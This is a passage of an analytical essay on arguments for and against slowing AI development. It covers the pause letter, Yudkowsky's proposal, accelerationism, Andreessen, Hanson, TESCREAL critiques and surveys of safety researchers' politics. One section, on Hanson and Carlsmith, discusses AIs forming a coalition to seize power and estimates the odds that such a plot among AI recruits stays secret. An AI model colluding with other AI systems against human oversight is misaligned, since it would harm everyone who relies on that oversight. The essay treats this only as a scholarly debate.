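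If the rival is certain to build, it is better to build too until *p* reaches 90%, however bad extinction would be, because in this game the danger is the same with one builder as with two. The case for restraint therefore depends on whether one side's restraint can change what the other side does or make its AI safer. Grace thought it could do both, since rivals can talk to each other and use each other's safety research. In a more detailed model, she supposed a 7% chance of doom and another 7% chance of a permanently mediocre future if nobody invested in safety. The rival was racing at full speed and had a 5% chance of spoiling a good outcome. If half of a player's safety work also helped the rival, the best strategy was still to put everything into safety and lose the race. Roughly speaking, this halved the combined 14% risk, whereas winning the race would only have avoided the rival's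 5%. She called the models crude and concluded only that the case for racing is far from obvious.

Grace also rejected the complaint that asking for a slowdown would betray friends at AI companies. Many of those friends agreed that AI might be catastrophic, and she thought none of them had a moral right to endanger everyone else. On Luddism, she argued that someone who expects AGI to destroy the world can leave it out of a technological utopia for the same reason they would leave out radioactive toothpaste. This defence works if the expectation is reasonable, so judging it means assessing the person's forecast rather than their character.

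Another of Grace's answers is more open to criticism. People had told her that regulators understand AI too poorly to write good rules, and she replied that someone who only wants to slow a field down doesn't need good rules, because clumsy ones usually slow it too. That is probably true, but it means accepting damage to harmless projects for the sake of delay. Critics would have strong grounds to object to that side effect, even though Grace wanted better medicine and thought existing kinds of AI could help provide it.

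### Barnett's case against the neo-Luddites

Four days later, Matthew Barnett's *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (2022) replied to people who wanted to go further than Grace. Digital artists had just protested against AI-generated images on the website ArtStation, and some of them were raising money for a lobbyist to seek stricter copyright law. Friends of Barnett's had suggested helping such groups, whatever their motives, because anything that slowed AI would gain time. Barnett sympathised with many of Grace's arguments but thought this plan was a mistake.

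Barnett argued that AI progress has several ingredients, chiefly computing power, data and algorithms, and that blocking one of them changes what kind of AI people build as well as when they build it. If the artists won and companies could train commercial models only on works in the public domain, the models might resemble a person from 95 years ago, and safety researchers might be unable to get data they needed for alignment. Computing and algorithms would keep improving, so a later repeal could cause a sudden jump in ability. He also argued that bad rules are hard to replace. He preferred to wait for rules designed around the risk of extinction, though he accepted that an alliance of desperation would make sense if very powerful AI were less than five years away.

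He also disagreed with the artists. He thought that cheap, personalised entertainment would be hugely valuable, and he expected most LessWrong readers to agree that protecting some workers' incomes was not worth a technologically poorer world. He was guessing about the readers, but his readiness to assume their agreement suggests how far the site's culture was from the artists' protest. The artists had more in common with the framework knitters of 1812, who also objected to owners using machines to undercut skilled work. One commenter, c.trout, was happy to reclaim the word "Luddite" and said that Barnett had misread the artists, who mostly wanted companies to ask permission or pay.

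A commenter called scasper made the most useful objection. He pointed out that nearly every restriction makes some safety research harder, so the question is whether it hampers that research more than it hampers dangerous research. Copyright law could reduce the income of companies that were racing ahead, and Barnett hadn't shown that alignment would suffer more. Lauro Langosco agreed that the slowdown was the clear first effect and that the harm to alignment was speculative. On the other side, Quintin Pope argued that language models acquire human values by imitating human writing, so a law that removed most of that writing from the training data could do serious damage.

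Vanessa Kosoy explained why both sides could be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer needs 10 units of computing power and data to build transformative AI with ideal algorithms and no safety measures, 20 to build it safely, and 100 to stumble on an unsafe version with today's crude methods. A limit of 50 would block the crude methods but still allow safe AI. A limit of 15 would allow only unsafe AI. A limit of 5 would delay transformative AI of any kind, but if governments then raised the limit gradually, unsafe AI would become possible before safe AI. Nobody knows the real numbers, and Kosoy called her conclusion uncertain.

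David Manheim objected to deciding in general whom to work with. He wanted to judge particular policies, and worried that Barnett's essay would encourage people to condemn any cooperation with outsiders. Barnett admitted that he had been vague, said he was not asking anyone to refuse to work with neo-Luddites, and restored the word "slightly" to his title. After these concessions, his argument is a reasonable warning against supporting a rule merely because it slows something down. That warning applies equally to Grace's tolerance of clumsy regulation.

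By then ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November, was already weakening the old reasons for restraint. The safety community had less to gain from staying on good terms with the laboratories if they were going to race anyway. One commenter on Akash's Effective Altruism Forum post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* complained that companies founded in the name of safety were now leading the race and that ChatGPT had drawn billions of dollars into capabilities research. Another urged effective altruists to give up their close ties to the industry.

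## 2023 and 2024: calls for a pause and the accelerationist reply

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute abandoned the position its president had taken in 2015. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It had 27,565 signatories by 5 May, including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whose research underlies modern AI, the economist Daron Acemoglu and, once again, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell. The chief executive of Stability AI, a company that makes image generators, also signed.

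The signatories wrote that they did not want "a pause on AI development in general". Companies could keep improving their existing systems, and everyone could enjoy a long "AI summer". The precedents they named were human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, eugenics and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make microbes more dangerous or more transmissible. Opposing all four is compatible with strong support for medicine. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) added that the request affected very few developers, and that a pause might apply only to training runs above some threshold of computing power. It also credited the Asilomar conference with making huge progress in biotechnology possible.

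Two passages of the letter go further than that. In one, the signatories ask whether people should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones". This question is not about extinction, and the Yorkshire croppers who broke machines in 1812 would have recognized the concern. In the other, they write that developers should build powerful AI only once people are confident that its effects will be positive. This reverses permissionless innovation by requiring developers to show that a product is safe before they build it. The rule covered only powerful AI, but a libertarian could reject it without any opinion about superintelligence, because earlier inventors could rarely have met such a standard.

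Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in TIME on 29 March that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, and that a mistake on the first real attempt would kill everyone. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would close the big computing clusters, track every graphics processor sold and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the cap over the years as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, he thought the participating countries should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

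He mentioned one possible exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology and not on text from the internet, but he would drop even this if it complicated the agreement. So he still wanted the medicine, but he would give up AI's help with it to get the halt. He opposed a single technology but accepted serious side effects for others, because scientists use the same processors for much other work, and a falling cap would eventually restrict some of it.

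Opponents cited the airstrikes and accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. In notes he added over the next two days, he distinguished lawful from unlawful force and pointed out that every law ultimately rests on force. As an example, he said he thinks NIMBY laws are wrong but would not endorse shooting the councillor who enforces them. He also denied proposing a nuclear first strike, explaining that he meant the risk that a nuclear power might retaliate after a conventional attack on its data centre. Some effective altruists were also alarmed. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, thought the call for pre-emptive strikes showed why the community needed to take its warnings against naive utilitarianism seriously.

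### The accelerationist case

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is older than either document. According to RealClearBooks' *Tech Strikes Back* (2024), a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, baffling many readers. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who often criticises the technology industry, called the people behind it "absolutely bonkers". The movement's first essay, which Know Your Meme quotes, set humanity the goal of preserving "the light of consciousness". It also said that "technocapital", the combined force of technology and markets, cannot be stopped.

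Beff Jezos and bayeslord, another pseudonymous writer, published the theory that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start with the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter tends to rearrange itself in ways that capture energy from its surroundings and dissipate it. They infer that the universe favours futures in which matter does this on a larger scale. They say that life is one result and intelligence is a better one, because clever organisms find energy that others miss. They describe capitalism as a form of intelligence, since it moves resources to the firms that use them best.

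Beff Jezos and bayeslord base their case against regulation on a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, which states that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variation in fitness among its members. They apply this to companies and technologies, arguing that a regulator who makes everyone behave alike reduces variation and so slows improvement. They also argue that no regulator can steer a system as complex as a civilisation, because information degrades as it passes up to the regulator.

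They conclude by asking people to follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up. They say that, unlike transhumanists, they have no particular loyalty to biological life. Beff Jezos calls himself a post-humanist and expects that minds will have to leave biology behind to reach the stars.

Most critics attack the step from physics to ethics. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, one writer says that when he points out that a tendency isn't good just because it is natural, accelerationists reply that resisting it is useless. But if nobody can stop technocapital, regulators can't either, and there is little need for a movement to oppose them. One reader of the *Notes* imagines a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because her body will return useful nitrogen to the soil. The use of Fisher's theorem is weak for a similar reason,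 since fitness in the theorem means success at reproducing, which a harmful virus can also have.

Not all accelerationists hold the cosmic version. *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) quotes with amusement a post in which Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, called himself a moderate Democrat and described e/acc as nonpartisan and devoted to human abundance. Those who do hold the cosmic version are not necessarily indifferent to extinction. In the comments on LessWrong's *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a defender writes that Beff Jezos thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less, and does not expect AI to kill everyone. The defender traces the disagreement to whether markets tend to make AI behave well, which a safety researcher can debate without discussing entropy.

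### Baptists, bootleggers and a list of enemies

On 6 June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of his venture-capital firm, a16z. Shin (2023) reported in Fortune that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. Three weeks earlier Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told the Senate that the government should license powerful AI. At the end of May, Altman and the heads of DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

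To explain why companies would warn people about their own product, Andreessen used an argument that the economist Bruce Yandle devised in 1983. Baptists want a ban on alcohol because they believe drinking is wrong, and their moral case for it helps bootleggers, who profit from selling illegal drink. Andreessen thinks this happened after the 2008 financial crisis, when reformers wanted to break up the largest banks and Congress passed a law under which those banks grew larger. He expects AI regulation to produce a cartel of big AI companies in the same way.

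Andreessen's "Baptists and bootleggers" argument is reasonable when applied to licensing. Compliance is cheaper per customer for a large company, and the Baptists' sincerity doesn't remove that advantage. The argument fits Yudkowsky's proposal badly, because a company has nothing to sell once governments have shut down its clusters. Andreessen also stretches the idea when he says that professional safety researchers are bootleggers because they are "paid to be doomers". Being paid to preach against alcohol doesn't make a Baptist minister a bootlegger. If a financial interest were enough, Andreessen would be one too, since he ends the essay by saying that his firm is thrilled to back AI engineers.

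He concedes that attacking motives is not enough and offers arguments about the danger itself. He writes that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He calls the contrary view unscientific because its holders can't say what would falsify it. Asking for a test is fair, but the toaster comparison doesn't address Yudkowsky's argument in TIME that the danger does not depend on whether AI is conscious. Yudkowsky was worried about a system that searches very effectively for ways to reach some result and is indifferent to the people in its way.

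Andreessen then describes AI risk as an apocalyptic cult, and lists "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI" among the events its members hope for. Yudkowsky had explicitly rejected that reading two months earlier. Andreessen also treats "alignment" as a campaign to censor what chatbots may say, which groups researchers who fear extinction with moderators who remove hate speech. He is less dismissive about misuse, agreeing that AI will help criminals and terrorists, and wants governments to enforce existing laws and use AI for defence. He considers Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk.

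SiliconANGLE (2023) reported all this as a complaint about Luddites, and by October Andreessen was using the word himself. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) credits technology and markets with nearly every improvement in human life. He wants much more energy, above all from nuclear fission, and a world population of 50 billion or more. He also lists enemies, which he describes as bad ideas, not bad people. They include "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "de-growth", which he considers part of a single sixty-year campaign against technology and life. The first two names on his alphabetical list of "patron saints" are the accounts of Beff Jezos and bayeslord.

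The phrase "existential risk" fits poorly with the other ideas Andreessen groups it with. Bostrom, who defined the term, counted a permanent halt to progress as an existential disaster, and Andreessen writes that his enemy is stagnation. Yudkowsky shares Andreessen's anger at the opponents of nuclear power. People who favour degrowth would reject all three men's ambitions. By treating these ideas as one campaign, Andreessen assumes that anyone who wants AI slowed must want less of everything, and he gives no evidence that existential-risk researchers do.

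The manifesto bears most directly on a pause where Andreessen calls deaths "a form of murder" if they could have been prevented by an AI that was itself prevented. On Bostrom's figure of 150,000 deaths a day, about 27 million people die during a six-month pause. If AI will eventually prevent a tenth of such deaths, and the pause delays all of this benefit by six months, it would lead to about 2.7 million deaths. With eight billion people alive, a pause that lowered the chance of extinction by one part in 3,000 would save as many lives on average, even ignoring future generations. If AI could prevent every death, the figure would be about one part in 300. Andreessen can call the pause murder because he puts the risk of extinction at roughly zero. For someone who puts it at 10%, the pause would be justified if six months of safety work could remove about a thirtieth of that risk, even assuming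 AI would end death. Nobody knows whether it could, and the pause might have helped less careful developers catch up.

Readers divided sharply over the manifesto. The pro-growth writer James Pethokoukis wrote in his introduction to *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that he had yet to find a word in it he disagreed with. Farrell (2023) counted 113 uses of "we believe" in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* and called the manifesto a creed for the "Religion of Progress". Some admirers of technology wanted a middle position. Buterin argued for d/acc, and the progress writer Jason Crawford for "solutionism", the view that people should take the problems of progress seriously and solve them.

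### How "doomer" and "decel" spread

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the directors had ties to effective altruism. Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive the board chose, had said a few months before that he favoured slowing AI down. Altman's supporters online called Shear and the directors "decels", short for decelerationists, and within five days Altman was back. Shear denied that the board had acted over any specific disagreement about safety, but many people had taken the affair as a battle between doomers and accelerationists. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describes how the crisis brought the phrase "effective accelerationism" into the mainstream. It argues that effective altruism and effective accelerationism both put a thin layer of philosophy over the industry's usual impulses.

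The next fight was over SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that had organised the one-sentence statement, so opponents could present the bill as the work of doomers. They also made a bootlegger argument, pointing out that the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems for safety. Hendrycks then gave up his stake. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

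SB 1047 would have let a developer with a safety plan train a model of any size without a pause, so a supporter of the bill might have disagreed with Yudkowsky about nearly everything except that there was a serious risk. Opponents called both Yudkowsky and the bill's supporters "doomers" and "decels", so the labels no longer showed what policy a person wanted.

### Hanson on fear of the future

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's former blogging partner, made a more careful version of the charge in April 2023. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that people who fear AI are really reacting to how strange the future will be. He assumes that human culture is very malleable, that it has changed at roughly the same speed as technology and the economy, and that this speed will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, our descendants will soon have values we would find alien,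 whether or not anyone builds AI, and if the change happens quickly enough, we will still be alive when they take over.

Hanson thinks the usual AI nightmare is close to this default. It differs in that the descendants are made of metal, the change is faster, and a single AI takes over, which makes it less likely to respect the property of the people it replaces. He finds the speed implausible and doubts that the metal matters. He then argues that people accept change because they can't see it coming, and vote against it when they can. Fifty years ago, he says, the public pictured a nuclear future unusually clearly and in effect rejected it, and something similar has happened with human genetic engineering. He thinks ChatGPT has given people another such glimpse of the future, and he fears they will stop AI, then the next big change, and so on until progress ends.

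In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Robin Hanson explains why he expects AI to be manageable. He expects many organisations to supply competing AIs, test them closely and pay for most of their failures. Where AIs might harm outsiders, he would extend legal liability and perhaps require insurance. He grants that a coalition of AIs might try to seize everything, but says the same is true of any group that expects to win, just as working adults could kill all the pensioners and take their savings. He thinks people refrain mainly because they fear being punished or becoming the next victims, and he expects AIs to have the same reasons. He accuses the doomers of "othering" AIs, as people have often done with foreigners.

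The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued against this accusation. Hanson is right that doomers fear future AIs much more than future humans, but to call that prejudice, he must also show that AIs are no more likely to kill everyone or leave the future worthless. Carlsmith thinks he has not. Training an AI to fit into the economy may not give it values like ours, and laws may not restrain AIs that hold most of the physical power. Carlsmith adds that fearing a murderer is not intolerance. The leading doomers also do not look down on machine minds as such. In his TIME article, Yudkowsky wrote that truly conscious digital minds ought to have rights and that nobody should own them.

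A reader defended Hanson on a different point, that AIs may not form a united side. Clever people could in principle defeat everyone else, but they have never tried because they don't think of themselves as a group. Each new recruit might also expose a plot. If each AI approached has a 1% chance of reporting the plotters, a plot with 100 recruits stays secret only about 37% of the time. That figure holds only if the AIs decide independently, but a hundred copies of one model might all decide the same way.

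Carlsmith accepts more of Hanson's argument about humans. Suppose that even without AI, our descendants' values would drift until we would find their world worthless, even after careful thought. Someone who wants a good future then has a reason to control what later generations value, just as alignment researchers want to control what AIs value. The idea makes Carlsmith uncomfortable, and he thinks it should make alignment researchers uncomfortable too. We are glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix our values. One answer is that Aristotle would have agreed with us about slavery after enough argument, so he would have failed by his own standards if he had prevented its abolition. Hanson can't use that answer, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with the change.

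If Hanson is right that fear of AI is mostly fear of visible change, the people who fear AI most should also be uneasy about nuclear power, genetic engineering and other vivid changes. That may well be true of much of the public, but it isn't true of the founders of AI safety, who wanted stranger futures than almost anyone and came to fear one route to them. A reader made this objection in a reply to Hanson, saying that he and his friends welcome new technologies in general.

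### Is AI an exception?

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, gave another reply in July 2023. When she argued for caution, people told her with a pitying smile that everyone thinks this time is different. She calls their mistake a bucket error, which means putting separate things into one mental container. In the standard example, a little girl misspells a word and cries because she thinks someone who can't spell can't be a writer.

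Elmore thinks "technology" is such a bucket. It contains ploughs, hair clips, glucose monitors that keep diabetics alive, and computer viruses built to do harm. These have so little in common that the average record of past technologies is a poor guide to a new one. People who cite that record also tend to leave out chemical and nuclear weapons, which governments have restricted without holding back progress in general. AI is a technology, but she thinks "weapon" or "alien mind" might describe it just as well, and each comparison leads to a different forecast. She believes that technological progress as a whole has done more good than harm, and that people who distrust all technology also make the mistake of judging it as a single category.

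An obvious objection is that every past opponent of a technology also claimed it was an exception. Someone who can choose which technologies to compare with AI can always find a frightening one, and a narrow category offers few cases to judge by. One of Elmore's readers defended "technology is good" as a rule of thumb, like "lying is bad", that strong enough evidence can override. He suspected that many people are biased against new inventions and that this affects how they judge AI. He also considered the existential risk from AI far too high and supported careful regulation, so the rule of thumb did not commit him to acceleration.

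Some invented numbers illustrate how strong the objection is. Suppose one feared technology in a thousand proves catastrophic, so the starting estimate for AI is 0.1%. If the specific evidence about AI is a hundred times more likely to turn up when the danger is real than when it isn't, the estimate rises to about 9%. If the evidence is only twice as likely, the estimate rises only to about 0.2%. The record of past alarms therefore matters a great deal, but it can't settle the question, because the answer also depends on the quality of the specific evidence. An opponent's feeling that AI is a special case doesn't raise the estimate, since the tractor's opponents felt the same way about the tractor.

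The starting estimate is uncertain. Some past alarms were justified, as with asbestos and leaded petrol, and a fair count would include them. Elmore also notes that if a technology had already ended the world, nobody would be here to record it, so the absence of extinctions is weaker evidence than it looks. Another of her readers gave AI a better than 80% chance of turning out well but still thought the remaining risk unacceptable. For him, AI could fit the general rule and still be too dangerous to rush, because people can withdraw a bad drug but could not undo an AI catastrophe.

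### The opposite charge: TESCREAL

While accelerationists were calling safety researchers Luddites, other critics, including Gebru, were calling them techno-utopians. The pause letter cited a paper she had co-written on the dangers of language models. She and her co-authors responded by criticising the letter, which they thought focused on imaginary future minds at the expense of people companies were already harming.

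In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres call the worldview behind such letters TESCREAL. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. They argue that these movements share members and donors and descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and that the hope of a posthuman utopia drives both the race to build AGI and much of the worry about it. Gebru and Torres propose building narrow systems with defined purposes instead, since engineers can't properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything. Andreessen would presumably dislike this proposal more than the pause letter, because they want people to give up on AGI altogether.

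Torres restated the case in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026) on 23 September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Torres says that the ultimate aims of AI safety, "as traditionally conceived", are broadly "pro-extinctionist", because a new posthuman species is supposed to succeed ours. On Torres's account, the founders Bostrom and Yudkowsky would not follow Bill Joy in renouncing dangerous technologies because that meant renouncing utopia too. Bostrom wrote the posthuman future into his definition of existential risk, and Yudkowsky hoped for a "glorious transhumanist future". Torres concludes that "alignment" means that superintelligence delivers the utopia these men imagined.

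The founders' early writings support much of this history, but the conclusion about alignment does not follow from it. Carlsmith distinguishes between preventing AI from killing everyone and securing a good future, and a researcher can work on the first without having a view about posthumans. A superintelligence also would not have to create a utopia to be aligned. If it cured diseases, obeyed its users and let people decide whether to change their bodies, most researchers would call it a success.

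Other objections concern the acronym TESCREAL. James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, has complained that it reduces varied traditions, some of them socialist, to one sinister movement. Many effective altruists joined to fight malaria and have never heard of cosmism. Torres now says that a TESCREAList is anyone who accepts the Silicon Valley worldview. That definition is wide enough to include both Beff Jezos, who wants AI as fast as possible, and Yudkowsky, who would accept bombing a data centre to prevent it. The word "pro-extinctionist" also suits some accelerationists better than safety researchers. Beff Jezos and bayeslord write that they have no particular allegiance to biological life, while Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that he feared a girl called Nina, who had just lost her first tooth, would not live to grow up.

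Critics accuse safety researchers both of being enemies of technology and of worshipping it. The extreme versions of these charges are incompatible, because nobody both dislikes technology in general and expects it to bring paradise. The milder versions are compatible, and Yudkowsky fits both. He has hoped for a transhumanist future for most of his life, and he wants to stop the technology he once expected to deliver it, for decades if necessary. The charges may also describe different people, since a field with thousands of members can include both disappointed utopians and people who never wanted a Singularity.

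The two groups of critics would predict different answers if safety researchers were asked whether people should build a superintelligence that had been proven safe. Researchers who dislike technology would mostly say no, and those who share the founders' hopes would enthusiastically say yes. Neither Andreessen nor Torres reports having asked researchers this question.

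## What surveys show about safety researchers' politics and views of technology

Surveys have asked safety researchers about their politics, their moral values and whether AI development should slow down. No published survey seems to have asked them whether people should build a superintelligence that had been proven safe. Effective altruists and readers of LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten have answered many more questions, including a few about other technologies, but most of them don't work on AI. None of these surveys used a random sample.

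### The survey closest to the question

In spring 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, ran an online survey of alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the answers of about 125 people. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong, and promised to give $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible response. Some respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, and others at small non-profits. 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. Most respondents were under 30, and 84% were men.

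About 55% called themselves politically progressive to some extent, and only four people called themselves conservative. The remaining 42% or so held various other views, and many wrote in their own label. Berg and colleagues give no separate figure for libertarians, so the libertarian share could be anywhere between zero and about 42%.

Questions about moral values are more informative. They produce scores for liberty, compassion and traditionalism. The liberty score measures how strongly someone values personal freedom, resists government control and supports the right to personal wealth. Researchers' liberty scores formed roughly a bell curve that leaned slightly towards liberty. If most safety researchers favoured state control, as some of their critics believe, the scores should cluster at the low end. Researchers scored high on compassion and very low on traditionalism, which covers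 respect for authority and for a community's customs. Their low traditionalism is some evidence against the idea that they are defending an old way of life against machines.

More than 60% agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development." The statement doesn't specify how long the slowdown should last, which systems it should cover or who would enforce it, so someone who wanted the voluntary six-month pause proposed in 2023 could agree, as could someone who wanted an indefinite worldwide halt, as Yudkowsky does. Berg and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict each person's answer from their personality and values, and the liberty score was the most useful predictor. They don't report the direction, though presumably people who valued liberty more were less keen on a pause. They suggest asking researchers how they would react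 if a government enforced one.

Two other statements were that alignment research with some chance of advancing capabilities should not be done, and that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. Respondents tended to disagree with both, although they predicted that their colleagues would see the two kinds of work as incompatible. Berg and colleagues think this is because respondents see capabilities advancing so quickly that alignment work could hardly speed them up. Some respondents also worked for companies that do both, which would have given them an obvious reason to disagree. Either way, many people who want AI slowed down apparently don't think that every improvement in AI is harmful.

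The survey also gives some support to critics who attribute fear of AI to temperament, though a forecast made by a nervous person can still be correct. Alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, which is sensitivity to negative emotion, and fewer than 15% had a strong taste for risk. But they also scored higher on openness to new ideas and experiences, which suggests that they don't dislike novelty. The general-population scores came from an earlier paper that tested the questionnaire, so some of the difference may reflect the researchers' age and education.

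### How far to trust the numbers

If the 125 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error for the 55% who are progressive would be

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 125) ≈ 0.087

or about 9 percentage points either way, so the true share would probably be between 46% and 64%. The four conservatives would imply a share of between about 1% and 8%. These ranges are narrow enough to show that conservatives are rare and too wide to show that progressives are a majority.

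But the respondents chose to take part, and the formula doesn't account for the errors this can cause. One later said they had seen the survey on the Slack workspace of AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to try alignment research. The camp was short of money, so the respondent filled in the survey mainly to send the camp $40, and wasn't sure they had done enough to count as an alignment researcher. The camp received $1,480 of the $3,720 that AE Studio gave away, or 37 of 93 donations at $40 each. AE Studio replied that only 7 of 124 respondents had said they were involved with the camp, and that others might have chosen it because it had publicly appealed for funds. AE Studio also said that about 80% of respondents were receiving funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year.

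The same respondent found in the public data that about 55% of researchers who had published a paper supported a pause, compared with about 75% of those who had not. The overall figure therefore depends on the share of respondents who had published. It would be 65% if half had published and 57% if nine in ten had. Recruiting ten thousand respondents in the same way would reduce the margin of error to about one point but would not make that share more representative. Anyone who cites the survey as evidence that two-thirds of safety researchers want to slow AI down should add that the share may be little more than half among those who have published.

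Another LessWrong user had started the survey and given up, partly because they expected senior people to ignore a questionnaire from a little-known company. AE Studio replied that a $40 donation for 15 minutes' work comes to $160 an hour. That is a good rate for someone who already planned to donate, but it wouldn't attract a researcher who doubted the survey would be useful.

AE Studio ran a similar survey of about 250 effective altruists at the same time, and it shows how much recruitment can affect results. The respondents rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than work on AI risk. In the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, someone who works on the much larger annual EA Survey objected that the most engaged members in its data favour causes concerned with the long-term future. AE Studio thought its own sample consisted almost entirely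 of highly engaged people. The critic replied that the EA Survey found the same pattern among its more than 500 respondents who worked for effective altruist organisations and 800 who worked directly on a cause.

The AE Studio results are also two and a half years old. In spring 2024 most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, and those who now do may also have changed their minds about a pause.

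### Effective altruists lean left

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has run the EA Survey of effective altruists for years. In *EA Survey 2022*, Sleegers and Moss report that 76.6% of their sample leaned left and 2.9% leaned right. The survey was completed by 3,567 people, but nobody can check whether they were typical because there is no list of all effective altruists.

The American public is much less left-leaning. In YouGov's *Political Viewpoint poll results* from late 2024, 26% of about 3,300 adult citizens placed themselves on the far left, left or centre-left, and 34% placed themselves on the right. Higher incomes don't explain the gap, since only 31% of people with incomes of $100,000 or more put themselves on the left. The comparison is rough because many effective altruists live in other countries, where "left" can mean something else.

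Readers of the 2022 results disagreed about why respondents leaned so strongly left. One, a self-described centre-right libertarian, thought such a strong skew would count as evidence of discrimination if it concerned race or sex. Another called the skew an artefact, arguing that educated city-dwellers say "left" to show which group they belong to but really believe in technocratic liberalism, meaning government by experts within a market economy. Someone asked why, in that case, so many had picked "left" when "centre-left" was available. A third explanation was that people on the left were more likely to have heard of effective altruism. In another survey by the same team, about twice as many Democrats as Republicans had heard of it. That would explain a ratio of about two to one, but people on the left outnumbered people on the right by 26 to one in the 2022 sample.

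By 2024 the number of respondents had fallen to 2,078, of whom 70% leaned left, 11.9% were in the centre, 7.3% were libertarian and 4.5% leaned right. The drop in the left-leaning share from 76.6% is too big to be chance, but it could reflect either changed minds or different participants. Among the respondents the survey team could match across both years, quite a few had moved from "left" to "centre-left", but the left-leaning share includes both, so those moves don't explain the drop. People on the left also didn't seem especially likely to drop out before the later survey.

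These figures are weak evidence about views of technology, because someone on the left may want degrowth or may want the government to build reactors and solar farms as fast as it can. But they are evidence against the suspicion that concern about AI is a conservative reaction to change, because these communities contain hardly any conservatives.

### LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten

LessWrong's readers are more libertarian. In a 2011 survey with 1,090 responses, 34.5% chose liberal, 32.3% libertarian, 26.6% socialist and 2.8% conservative. In *2022 Survey Results*, libertarians came first with 33.9%, ahead of liberals with 27.3%. A year later, liberals led with 32.3%, followed by libertarians with 25.2% and social democrats with 22.3%.

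The volunteer who organised both of these later surveys suspected that he had distorted the 2022 result by letting people who chose "Other" write in their own label. But only ten people did so, and even if all of them had picked "liberal" instead, libertarians would still have outnumbered liberals by 56 to 55. The libertarian share fell by almost nine points in 2023. Chance does not fully explain this, because with 165 people answering the question in 2022 and 493 in 2023, random variation would rarely move the share by more than about eight points. A change in who took part may account for some of the fall, because the organiser advertised the 2023 survey in more places, and about one respondent in six found it through the chat service Discord.

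The 2022 figures need extra caution because only 186 people took part, compared with 3,083 in 2016. The published tables also contain errors. In one, 123 people said they had voted and 40 said they had not, while in another the numbers are reversed. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 results show safety researchers separately. People who worked or studied in AI made up 18% of respondents in 2022 and 16% in 2023, but some of them presumably build AI systems rather than work on safety.

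Surveys of readers of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, are far bigger. *ACX Survey Results 2024* has 5,981 respondents and *ACX Survey Results 2025* has 5,975. In a breakdown posted in 2024, nearly 70% of the blog's readers were on the left half of a political scale. The most common labels were liberal, social democrat and libertarian, in that order. Readers who also identified with LessWrong were a little further left and more likely to be libertarian.

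| Group and year | Respondents | On the left | Libertarian | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers, 2024 | about 125 | about 55% | not reported | about 3% |
| LessWrong readers, 2011 | 1,090 | 61% | 32.3% | 2.8% |
| LessWrong readers, 2022 | 186 | 50% | 33.9% | 2% |
| LessWrong readers, 2023 | 558 | 61% | 25.2% | 2% |
| Effective altruists, 2022 | 3,567 | 76.6% | not reported | 2.9% |
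| Effective altruists, 2024 | 2,078 | 70% | 7.3% | 4.5% |
| Effective altruists who read Astral Codex Ten, 2024 | not reported | about 80% | 15.3% | 4% |

*For LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten, "on the left" adds together liberals, social democrats and socialists where the survey offered those labels, and "on the right" counts only people who chose "conservative".*

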